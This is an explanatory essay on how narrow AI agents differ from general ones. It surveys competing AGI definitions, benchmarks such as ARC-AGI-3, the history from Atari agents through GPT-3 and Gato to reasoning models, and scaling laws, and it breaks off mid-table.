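# From narrow AI agents to general ones: the advances in theory, ethics and computing power said to be needed

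## What makes an AI agent narrow or general?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and reacting to their results. A chess program is an agent because it keeps choosing moves in response to its opponent's until the game ends. It is a narrow agent, meaning that it is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and has almost no skills that carry over to other work. A general agent would be competent at most kinds of cognitive task, including kinds it wasn't built for. A system about as capable as a person across that range is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

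For decades nearly all working agents were narrow. The strongest agents of 2026 handle many kinds of tasks, and researchers disagree about what still separates them from a fully general system. Some point to computing power, some to missing theory, and some hold that progress in ethics is also needed. Part of the disagreement is about the word "general", which has at least four worked-out definitions.

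*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard meaning for "agent" either. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, stresses that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that vary by degree: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change in its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. An agent can act independently and have large effects but still be narrow. For example, the paper rates a Waymo self-driving car higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for both autonomy and efficacy, but lower for generality.

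### The parts of a present-day agent

The core of most current agents is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. It should assign a high probability to "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is". The network is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts. Training stores the fact about Paris in the weights, without a programmer entering it. It does this by changing a great many weights by small amounts until "Paris" becomes the likely continuation.

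Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and it uses large amounts of text and other data. In a typical step, the network predicts each next word in a passage, such as one from an encyclopaedia, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely. For example, a model attempts a programming problem many times, an automatic test checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the programs that passed.

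In-context learning does not change a model's weights. If a user explains the rules of a card game she invented, the model can play it for the rest of the conversation because the rules are still in its input. It cannot play the game in a new conversation unless it is given the rules again.

Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding software around it, usually called a harness or scaffold. The harness shows the model what has happened, carries out the actions it picks (a click, a web search, a line of code) and controls how much of the past the model can still see. The harness therefore matters a good deal in deciding whether the model or the whole agent is general.

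### Counting the tasks

The most familiar approach is to ask how many tasks a system can do, and how well. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates these separately, as generality and performance. Performance has five levels above "No AI". Generality is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

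| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4 Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
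| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes) | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made it Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreads the grid when it says that Morris and colleagues considered current systems "Competent" narrow AI with no level of AGI at all. The original gives them the narrow rating only for a subset of tasks.

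Whether a system counts as general depends on what "most" means. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, since people who fail at some tasks are still generally intelligent. A claim that a system is general is easier to refute than to establish, because a critic only has to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

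Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two-way split between narrow and general with six grades. A G.0 system can't do any task in any domain. A G.1 system has a single speciality and can't transfer its skill even to closely related tasks; their example is AlphaGo. A G.2 system masters a group of related tasks. Waymo is G.2 because driving involves many tasks with a common structure. A G.3 system works across domains that require different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. The grades are coarse enough that ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both G.3, although the later system could operate a computer and the earlier one could only chat. The progress between them shows up under autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity instead.

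A deeper problem with counting tasks is that a developer could train a system on a thousand of them one by one and get something that looks broad but cannot do a new one. Morris and colleagues guard against this by making the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. This is sensible, but it makes much of the definition depend on one requirement.

### Averaging over every possible environment

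Shane Legg, later one of the co-authors of *Levels of AGI*, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that nobody should choose the tasks. Their measure covers all of them at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything observed so far. μ is one environment, such as a maze with rewards in it, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. V is the total reward, never more than 1, that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ. Each environment's weight in the sum is 2 to the power of minus K(μ). Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

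Simple environments count for more. An environment that a 10-bit program can generate has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth. A narrow agent, on this definition, does well in one environment but has a low average score. A chess program, for example, earns reward at chess and close to nothing elsewhere, so its score is tiny however well it plays.

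No one can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program as a generator of μ, and some of those programs never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. There are also infinitely many environments, and their weights depend on the programming language used to measure length. Hutter had already described the agent that would do best by this standard, AIXI, which weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a theoretical benchmark rather than something to build. The formula gives "general" a precise meaning, but it has no human reference point and no score at which an agent becomes general.

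### Matching a human profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) apply to machines a measure of general ability that psychologists have long had for people. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take the list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of human test results to group abilities that tend to go together. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, they leave out six physical or sensory domains and build ten from the rest. Each is worth 10 points.

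| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

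The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Ten points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 barely had, and another seventeen from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Speed and the two long-term memory domains, storage and retrieval, contributed nothing. Storage means taking in new information and keeping it; a typical test question is about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system last weekend. Retrieval covers access to what the system already knows, and both models scored none of its four points for avoiding invented facts.

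Weighting the same answers differently changes the total. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would fall to about 51%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 each and the other seven shared 40 equally, it would rise to 74%. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero, because it scored zero for storage. Multiplication arguably fits the authors' view better, since they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They partly concede the point, writing that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the score.

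The weights inside the domains matter too, especially for agents. Planning a sequence of actions is worth 1 point in 100, while the quality of the system's synthetic voice is worth 3. A system could therefore come close to full marks and still be a poor agent, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency altogether. The same paper lists choices left to the graders, including how to weight the domains, what memory conditions to set during the test and how to add up the scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, so a flawless reasoner without a body could score at most 50%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) objects that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

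Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how far AI is from AGI now.

### Learning new skills quickly

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that all such tallies measure skill rather than intelligence. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes his argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general reasoning capacity. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this measure, if two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed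 ten million.

Chollet published the argument along with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released its third generation, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. An agent faces unfamiliar games without instructions and has to explore them, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as what novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation have in common. The organisation also compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took on the same levels, which brings the test close to Chollet's definition. However, it does not count the model's pretraining against it, as a strict reading of Chollet would.

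People can solve all of the games. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports lower scores for the next releases, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to a report published that day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

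### The model or the system around it?

The same model earned both scores, and the harness accounts for the difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

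TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On this test, keeping earlier thoughts helped more than thinking longer. TNW also warns against the most widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness. TNW had made that mistake in its own launch coverage.

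Neither run tested a bare model, since the Standard harness supplies a notebook of sorts, and a language model with no harness takes no actions at all. "Narrow" and "general" therefore describe the whole system of model and harness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar view in their work on governance, finding that the profile of one underlying model can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. One could still give the model less credit because of what the harness contributed, and Hendrycks and colleagues would have some sympathy with that. They use the phrase "capability contortions" for arrangements in which a strength covers up a weakness, such as a very long input standing in for the ability to store new memories.

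This does not make every harness acceptable. If engineers have to write a new one for each task, the generality comes from them rather than the system. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter contains no knowledge of particular games, and its two functions would help with almost any long task. The 99.9% result is therefore decent evidence that the system learns unfamiliar games about as well as people do, but the 62.7% figure is still the one to use for comparing companies.

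### The quarrel over an "AGI era"

Astra's launch set off an argument in September 2026 over whether an "AGI era" had begun. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, disputed that it is.

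The two camps were largely applying different definitions. For those who follow Chollet, playing games without instructions as efficiently as humans do is close to the core of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-style puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of 10 points, so a perfect result could have raised its total from 57% to at most 60%. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which a score on unfamiliar games does not directly measure. Hendrycks had earlier doubted that the argument was worth having. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), of which he was the lead author, called the term AGI "not very useful" and advised governments to watch particular dangerous capabilities instead, such as expert-level virology.

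### What is missing depends on the definition

If generality means breadth, the gap between the best current systems and a general agent consists of the ordinary cognitive tasks those systems still fail at or do unreliably. None of these shortcomings obviously requires a new idea to fix. Developers can work through them with more data and training, though a sceptic can keep adding to the list.

Under Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, no particular skill would make a narrow agent general. Every real agent falls short of an ideal that would need unlimited computation, and faster hardware or better theory could bring agents closer to it. Someone who thinks about AGI in these terms will naturally see computing power as the main constraint.

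Under Chollet's definition, skill gained from more data does not count, so developers cannot rely on their favourite remedy of adding data. Before 2026, agents clearly fell short by this definition because they learned poorly from little experience. Since Astra, the open question has been whether the efficiency that ARC Prize measured carries over from games to less tidy settings, where feedback is slow and nobody has defined success.

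The human profile gives the most specific list: storing new memories, avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, and speed. The first, continual learning, is the one people most often call a missing breakthrough. ARC-AGI-3 barely tests it, because a system only has to remember for the length of a game. The charter's economic standard would add the ability to stay on course through jobs that take a person days or weeks.

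None of these lists includes ethics. Morris and colleagues raise it only when discussing the order in which a system gains abilities, warning that strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. A system could reach their highest level of general performance without it. Anyone who says a general agent requires advances in ethics must therefore either be using a more demanding definition of "general" or be talking about the conditions under which people should build and release one.

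## How did agents built for one task give way to agents that do many?

In the early 1990s, the program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers had less success. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recall that many people then concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice pushed the program into positions it would not have explored by itself. At that point, even the method for building a game-playing agent was narrow. Researchers developed general methods for building agents first, and some years later built single agents that could do many tasks.

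### One recipe, a new network for every game

Mnih and colleagues worked at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought. Their agent learned seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A neural network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how much future reward each possible joystick action would bring. This estimate is Q. Training pushed the Q of each action the agent had taken towards a target:

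$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that shooting an enemy earns 1 point, the agent estimates that the best next action is worth 5, and γ is 0.99. The target for shooting is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the agent also stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, which kept the learning stable.

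DeepMind used the same design and settings for all seven games, except that the agent looked at every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible at the usual interval. The agent beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. At Seaquest it averaged 1,705 points against the expert's 28,010, and it was also far behind at Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the long-range strategy those games require. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, a few Atari games proved hard to play well, and a 2020 paper reported success on 57 games after adding a controller that managed the learning in each one.

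Learning one game did not help the agent play another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second. The human expert practiced each game for about two hours.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used one learning method for several board games, as the earlier agent had for Atari games, but played to a far higher standard. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to decide which continuations to examine. The program plays itself, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those produced by the search and its estimates come closer to the actual results. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and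 colleagues (2017) started from AlphaGo Zero, a program for Go, and removed the features that suited only Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero treated rotated positions as equivalent, which doesn't work in chess, and treated every game as either a win or a loss.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied heavily on its network to choose which moves to search.

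Still, Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and the chess version could not play shogi. The method also needs exact rules, so that the search can work out what each move leads to, and a clear result at the end, and most jobs have neither. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) later distinguished between using one network design for many tasks and using one network, with the same weights, for all of them. In 2017, DeepMind's best-known game agents did only the first.

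### Tasks described in words

OpenAI's GPT-3 did not need separate training for each task. Before GPT-3, getting a language model to perform well on a new task had typically meant collecting thousands of examples and training it further. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 175 billion weights to predict the next word in a large body of text, then left the weights unchanged. They gave it a task by writing an instruction into its input, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples.

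GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several, all without looking anything up. The last score matched or beat those of the best systems trained specifically for the test under the same conditions. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones, which suggested that the ability to pick up a task from its description improved with size.

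GPT-3 was poor at comparisons, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another or whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. Brown and colleagues were also unsure how much it was learning from the examples, since it may have been recognising tasks it had met in pretraining. They thought it was probably learning something new when it used an invented word after seeing one definition, but that its ability to translate must have come from pretraining. GPT-3 also only produced text, so it was not yet an agent in any useful sense.

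### Why predicting text brought breadth

Training rewards a chess network only for getting better at chess, whereas training a network to predict text rewards many skills because text contains so many tasks. To predict the next word in a list of English words and their French equivalents, a network has to translate. To predict the end of a line of arithmetic, it has to add, and to predict the last page of a detective story, it helps to have followed the clues. A single training objective therefore covers thousands of tasks that nobody listed, and developers need no simulator or scoring rule for any of them. People had also already written the training data, whereas the Atari agent had to generate its own by playing.

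The other advantage of language is that it can describe a task as well as carry it out. The Atari network took pixels as input and had between 4 and 18 joystick actions as output, so a user had no way to tell it to lose slowly or to play a different game. With GPT-3, the request and the answer are both text, so a new task needs no new type of input or output.

If this explanation is right, the agents' range of skills should roughly match what the text covers, and they should be weaker at skills that people rarely write down, such as balancing a pole or gripping a block. DeepMind's next general agent provided some evidence on this.

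### One set of weights for 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues built Gato at DeepMind in 2022 by treating all its data as if it were text. They converted words, patches of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into one long sequence of numbers, and trained a single network with 1.2 billion weights to predict the words and actions in it. For games and robotics, Gato learned mostly by imitating specialist agents, each of which had already learned its own task.

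With one set of weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, it scored above half the specialist's score, counting random play as zero. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari did so in 44, so generality lowered performance on Atari, at least at that size. They had kept Gato small so that it could control the robot in real time.

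To test how well Gato learned new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data, then gave smaller versions of the model a limited number of demonstrations and further training. Broad pretraining helped with balancing a pole and with a simulated assembly job. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made performance on the assembly job worse. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, possibly because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. Broad pretraining helped when the new task resembled the old ones, but what the models had learned from text didn't carry over to motor control. These results may not hold for much larger models.

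Gato also couldn't learn a new task from examples in its input, the ability that made GPT-3 useful. Its input held 1,024 tokens (the units of the sequence), too few for an informative demonstration of an unfamiliar control task, so each new skill required a change to the weights. With that extra training, it could learn fast. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, which took people 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

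### Language models that act

Today's agents developed mainly from language models like GPT-3. Developers put these models in software that lets them use tools, then trained them on long tasks with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning between actions. Schneider's *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) identifies deeper reasoning and interaction with an environment as the two main changes from earlier chatbots. A reasoning model may work on one request for minutes or hours, while ChatGPT in 2022 answered almost at once.

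The gains varied by task. GPT-4o scored below 10% on ARC puzzles, Chollet's tests of on-the-spot reasoning. Schneider reports a gain of more than 35% on these puzzles from raising a newer model's reasoning effort from none to high. Reasoning made little difference to translation or multiple-choice tests of knowledge. That pattern makes sense if the new training taught models to work through problems but added few facts.

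Li, Mao and colleagues argued in *NGENT* (2025) that agents were still confined to their domains. An agent that was good at playing characters tended to be mediocre at programming or operating a computer, and vice versa, even when it was built on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. This was partly because companies were tuning agents for one market at a time, and it is much less true of agents in late 2026. But the limitation still applies to physical tasks. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in Transformer, points out that language models have absorbed every book on driving and still can't drive a car, while Waymo's system drives well but couldn't have written the article.

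### What Russell and LeCun thought was missing

Meanwhile, several prominent researchers published lists of what AI still lacked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave one of the best known in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated it in a getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He said human-level AI would need real understanding of language, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the ability to manage its own thinking, and planning over long periods. He considered the last the most important. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, he said, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about muscles. People cope by planning with high-level actions ("drive to work") and filling in the details as they go, but machines mostly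 could not find such actions for themselves.

In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called for machines that learn from limited experience, predict the results of their actions with a world model, and plan at several levels of detail.

In the table, "scale" means more data, computing power and engineering applied to text prediction, the method GPT-3 used. "Worked around" means agents get much of the benefit of an ability without having it.

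| Item | Whose list | Why it seemed necessary | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real understanding of language | Russell | Models read far more than any person, yet their grasp of it was brittle | Largely met, mainly by scale |
| Managing its own thinking | Russell | An agent can't consider everything, so it has to choose what is worth thinking about | Met by a new method, with help from the harness |
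| Long-range planning with high-level actions | Both | Real activities involve too many small decisions to plan one by one | Partly met by a new method; unreliable on long jobs |
| Cumulative learning of concepts | Russell | Otherwise an agent keeps starting from scratch | Worked around with notes, skill files and long inputs |
| Learning from limited experience | LeCun | A person can learn to drive in about 50 hours | Worked around with pretraining and examples in the input |
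| A world model for predicting the results of actions | LeCun | An agent could test an action before taking it | Still missing in general form; its necessity is disputed |

Language shows the clearest gains from scale. By 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the human profile of Hendrycks and colleagues. Three years earlier, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) had called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that AI simply needed more data or computing power, because language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any human had read and still understood it in a brittle, often parrot-like way. That was a reasonable inference at the time. Scale doesn't explain all of the progress since, because companies had also trained models on human feedback. Models also still invented facts, although Schneider finds that agents which check their own work and look things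 up make fewer errors.

### Was reasoning training a breakthrough?

The argument about scale depends on whether agents can manage their own thinking. AlphaZero did this to a degree by choosing which few moves to examine, but only within a board game. Reasoning models do it for problems in general. They break a problem into parts, notice when an approach is failing and try another. They learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning.

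This seems to count as a breakthrough as defined here, an idea that more of the existing method would not have supplied. The method in 2022 was text prediction followed by some tuning on human feedback. GPT-4o was a far larger investment in roughly that approach than GPT-3 had been, and it still failed at puzzles that ordinary people find simple. One could argue instead that developers just combined known parts and spent more on them, since reinforcement learning was decades old and Brown and colleagues had named it as a promising addition to text prediction in 2020. The new method did need a big pretrained model, because trial and error teaches little to a system that never produces a right answer. Scale made the idea usable, and may be why it worked when it did.

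The same training also improved planning, with unexpected help from human writing. Russell wanted machines to *discover* high-level actions, but language models mostly didn't have to, because human writing is full of them. "Book the flights" and "fix the failing test", for example, are names for long sequences of smaller steps. An agent that has learned these names can plan with them. In work where nobody has yet described the useful steps, an agent would have to invent its own, and the problem Russell identified is probably still unsolved there.

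Reliability is the other gap. Transformer reports that the leading models are getting better at breaking a goal into steps but often can't be relied on over long tasks. This is partly because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job about 54% of the time and a 200-step job about 0.2% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their errors do much better, which is one reason reasoning training helped with long tasks as well as hard ones.

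The two items marked as worked around are similar. Agents now keep notes, store past attempts and write themselves "skills", which are files of instructions and code for a recurring job. As Schneider points out, this changes the model's instructions but not its weights, and lasting updates to the weights remain an open challenge. Likewise, a model can pick up a task from a few examples, but only after pretraining on more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A workaround may be good enough for a useful agent, but it doesn't support the claim that scale would supply the missing ability.

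Scale accounts for at most one of the six items. Russell and LeCun were right that most of the others would take something besides larger runs of text prediction, but they were less accurate about what that would be. In his 2022 essay, Russell thought it likely that over the coming decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole job from data, towards modular systems built on logic and probability. He admitted that many colleagues disagreed. One of his reasons was that flagship projects such as self-driving cars might fail. Four years later, self-driving cars are carrying passengers and the leading agents still have a single large network at their core. The prediction has until 2032 to run, but so far it looks wrong, although agents do call on calculators, databases and code, which is a kind of modularity.

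### Scoring with hindsight

All of these verdicts are made in hindsight, and the items on Russell's list are vague enough for that to affect the result. Russell asked for "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language, and anyone can declare that met or unmet by changing what counts as superficial. In *If We Succeed* he expected ordinary progress to produce search engines that read and, "in a shallow sense", understood almost everything ever written. A defender of his list could say that today's models are those shallow systems and that the breakthrough is still to come. This is hard to rule out, but it becomes less plausible as models successfully carry out unfamiliar instructions.

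Predictions that name the remedy in advance leave less room for this. The best example comes from Brown and colleagues, the team that did most to popularise scaling. They wrote in 2020 that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding learning objectives from humans, reinforcement learning, and other kinds of data such as images. Developers later adopted all three. This doesn't prove they were necessary, because nobody knows how far pure text prediction would have got with the same money. But the team's record on what kind of fix would work is still better than Russell's or LeCun's, perhaps because they were looking at the failures of a particular system.

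The physicist Anthony Aguirre went further in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* (2025). He listed fifteen capabilities in which AI fell short of human experts and estimated how likely each was to arrive through scaling, other known techniques or new ones. He gave planning 10%, 85% and 5%, and learning and memory 5%, 80% and 15%. For reasoning he put 95% on scaling, but he had revised that row after reasoning models appeared, so it partly reflects hindsight, and its three figures add up to 105%. He also counted the new training as scaling, and labelling it differently could have changed the estimate considerably.

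Aguirre concluded that AI was "quite on-track" to exceed human intelligence with scaling or known techniques. Leaving sentience aside, he thought the world model was the capability most likely to need a new technique, at 30%, so his estimates imply at least a 30% chance that something on the list would need one. Most of the other items on his list are still undecided, so people can score them later against the odds he gave.

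Another check is to rescore the table more strictly or more generously. A strict judge would mark language as unmet because models still make things up. A generous one would count notes and skill files as cumulative learning, and might call reasoning training an ordinary refinement. Even the generous judge would have to grant that reinforcement learning improved reasoning in a way that larger runs of text prediction had not, and that a deployed model's weights still don't change with experience.

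## Would more training of the present kind be enough?

Pretraining models to predict ever more text did not by itself produce agents that reason and plan well, so developers added reinforcement learning. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model was trained with it, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. Training of the present kind therefore means pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on many tasks. Some researchers think much more of this training would produce a general agent, while others think a general agent needs something that neither stage can supply.

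### What the scaling law predicts

Confidence in scale began with a regularity in pretraining. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that one formula described their losses well:

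$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with N is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the term with D is the extra loss from using finite data. The team estimated from its experiments that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI later fitted the same formula to the same data and got somewhat different constants.

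DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the weights and ten times the data would take about 100 times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.81. The probability typically given to the right token would rise from 14% to 16%, with a ceiling of about 18%. Under the formula, more weights and data always lower the loss, but each step takes far more computing power than the one before.

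A lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability, because the loss is an average over all text. A model can lower it by getting better at football reports and polite emails while making no progress on proofs, where correctness may depend on a few tokens. An ability can also appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, so nobody can tell from the loss curve when it will appear. For example, if a task has ten steps that must all be right, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. And however low its loss, a model cannot keep what it learns after deployment if its weights stay fixed.

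### The bet on checkable tasks

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that AI companies are betting they can build general problem-solving skill by training models on millions of tasks whose results a computer can check, in thousands of simulated settings. This skill would include the ability to keep making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. An agent that had it could do work it was never trained for.

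By Dwarkesh's estimate, models learn about a millionth as much as people do from each piece of training data. Those who bet on more training of the present kind care more about how quickly a model learns within a session, because a company trains it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On memory, they argue that a new employee may need six months to become useful, and if a model's input could hold six months of experience, its weights might never have to change.

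They can also point to results from 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading models went that year from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Most of this improvement came from reinforcement learning and similar techniques, without larger training runs. This is good evidence that these newer techniques work, but weaker evidence that no others are needed. Bengio and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that developers had more techniques to discover.

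Dwarkesh doubts that the bet will succeed everywhere. Agents have improved much more slowly at using a computer's screen and mouse than at coding, he notes, although both are easy to check. It is easy to tell, for example, whether an online order went through. He thinks that for agents to improve quickly, a task must also be "grindable", meaning that an agent can repeat it cheaply, many times, from an identical starting point.

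A thousand copies of an agent can try to add the same missing feature to identical copies of a program, so their results differ only because of the choices they make. But a company can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. It can build replicas of popular websites and applications, but so far this takes a lot of human labour.

| Work | Can a computer check the result? | Can an agent repeat it cheaply? |
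|---|---|---|
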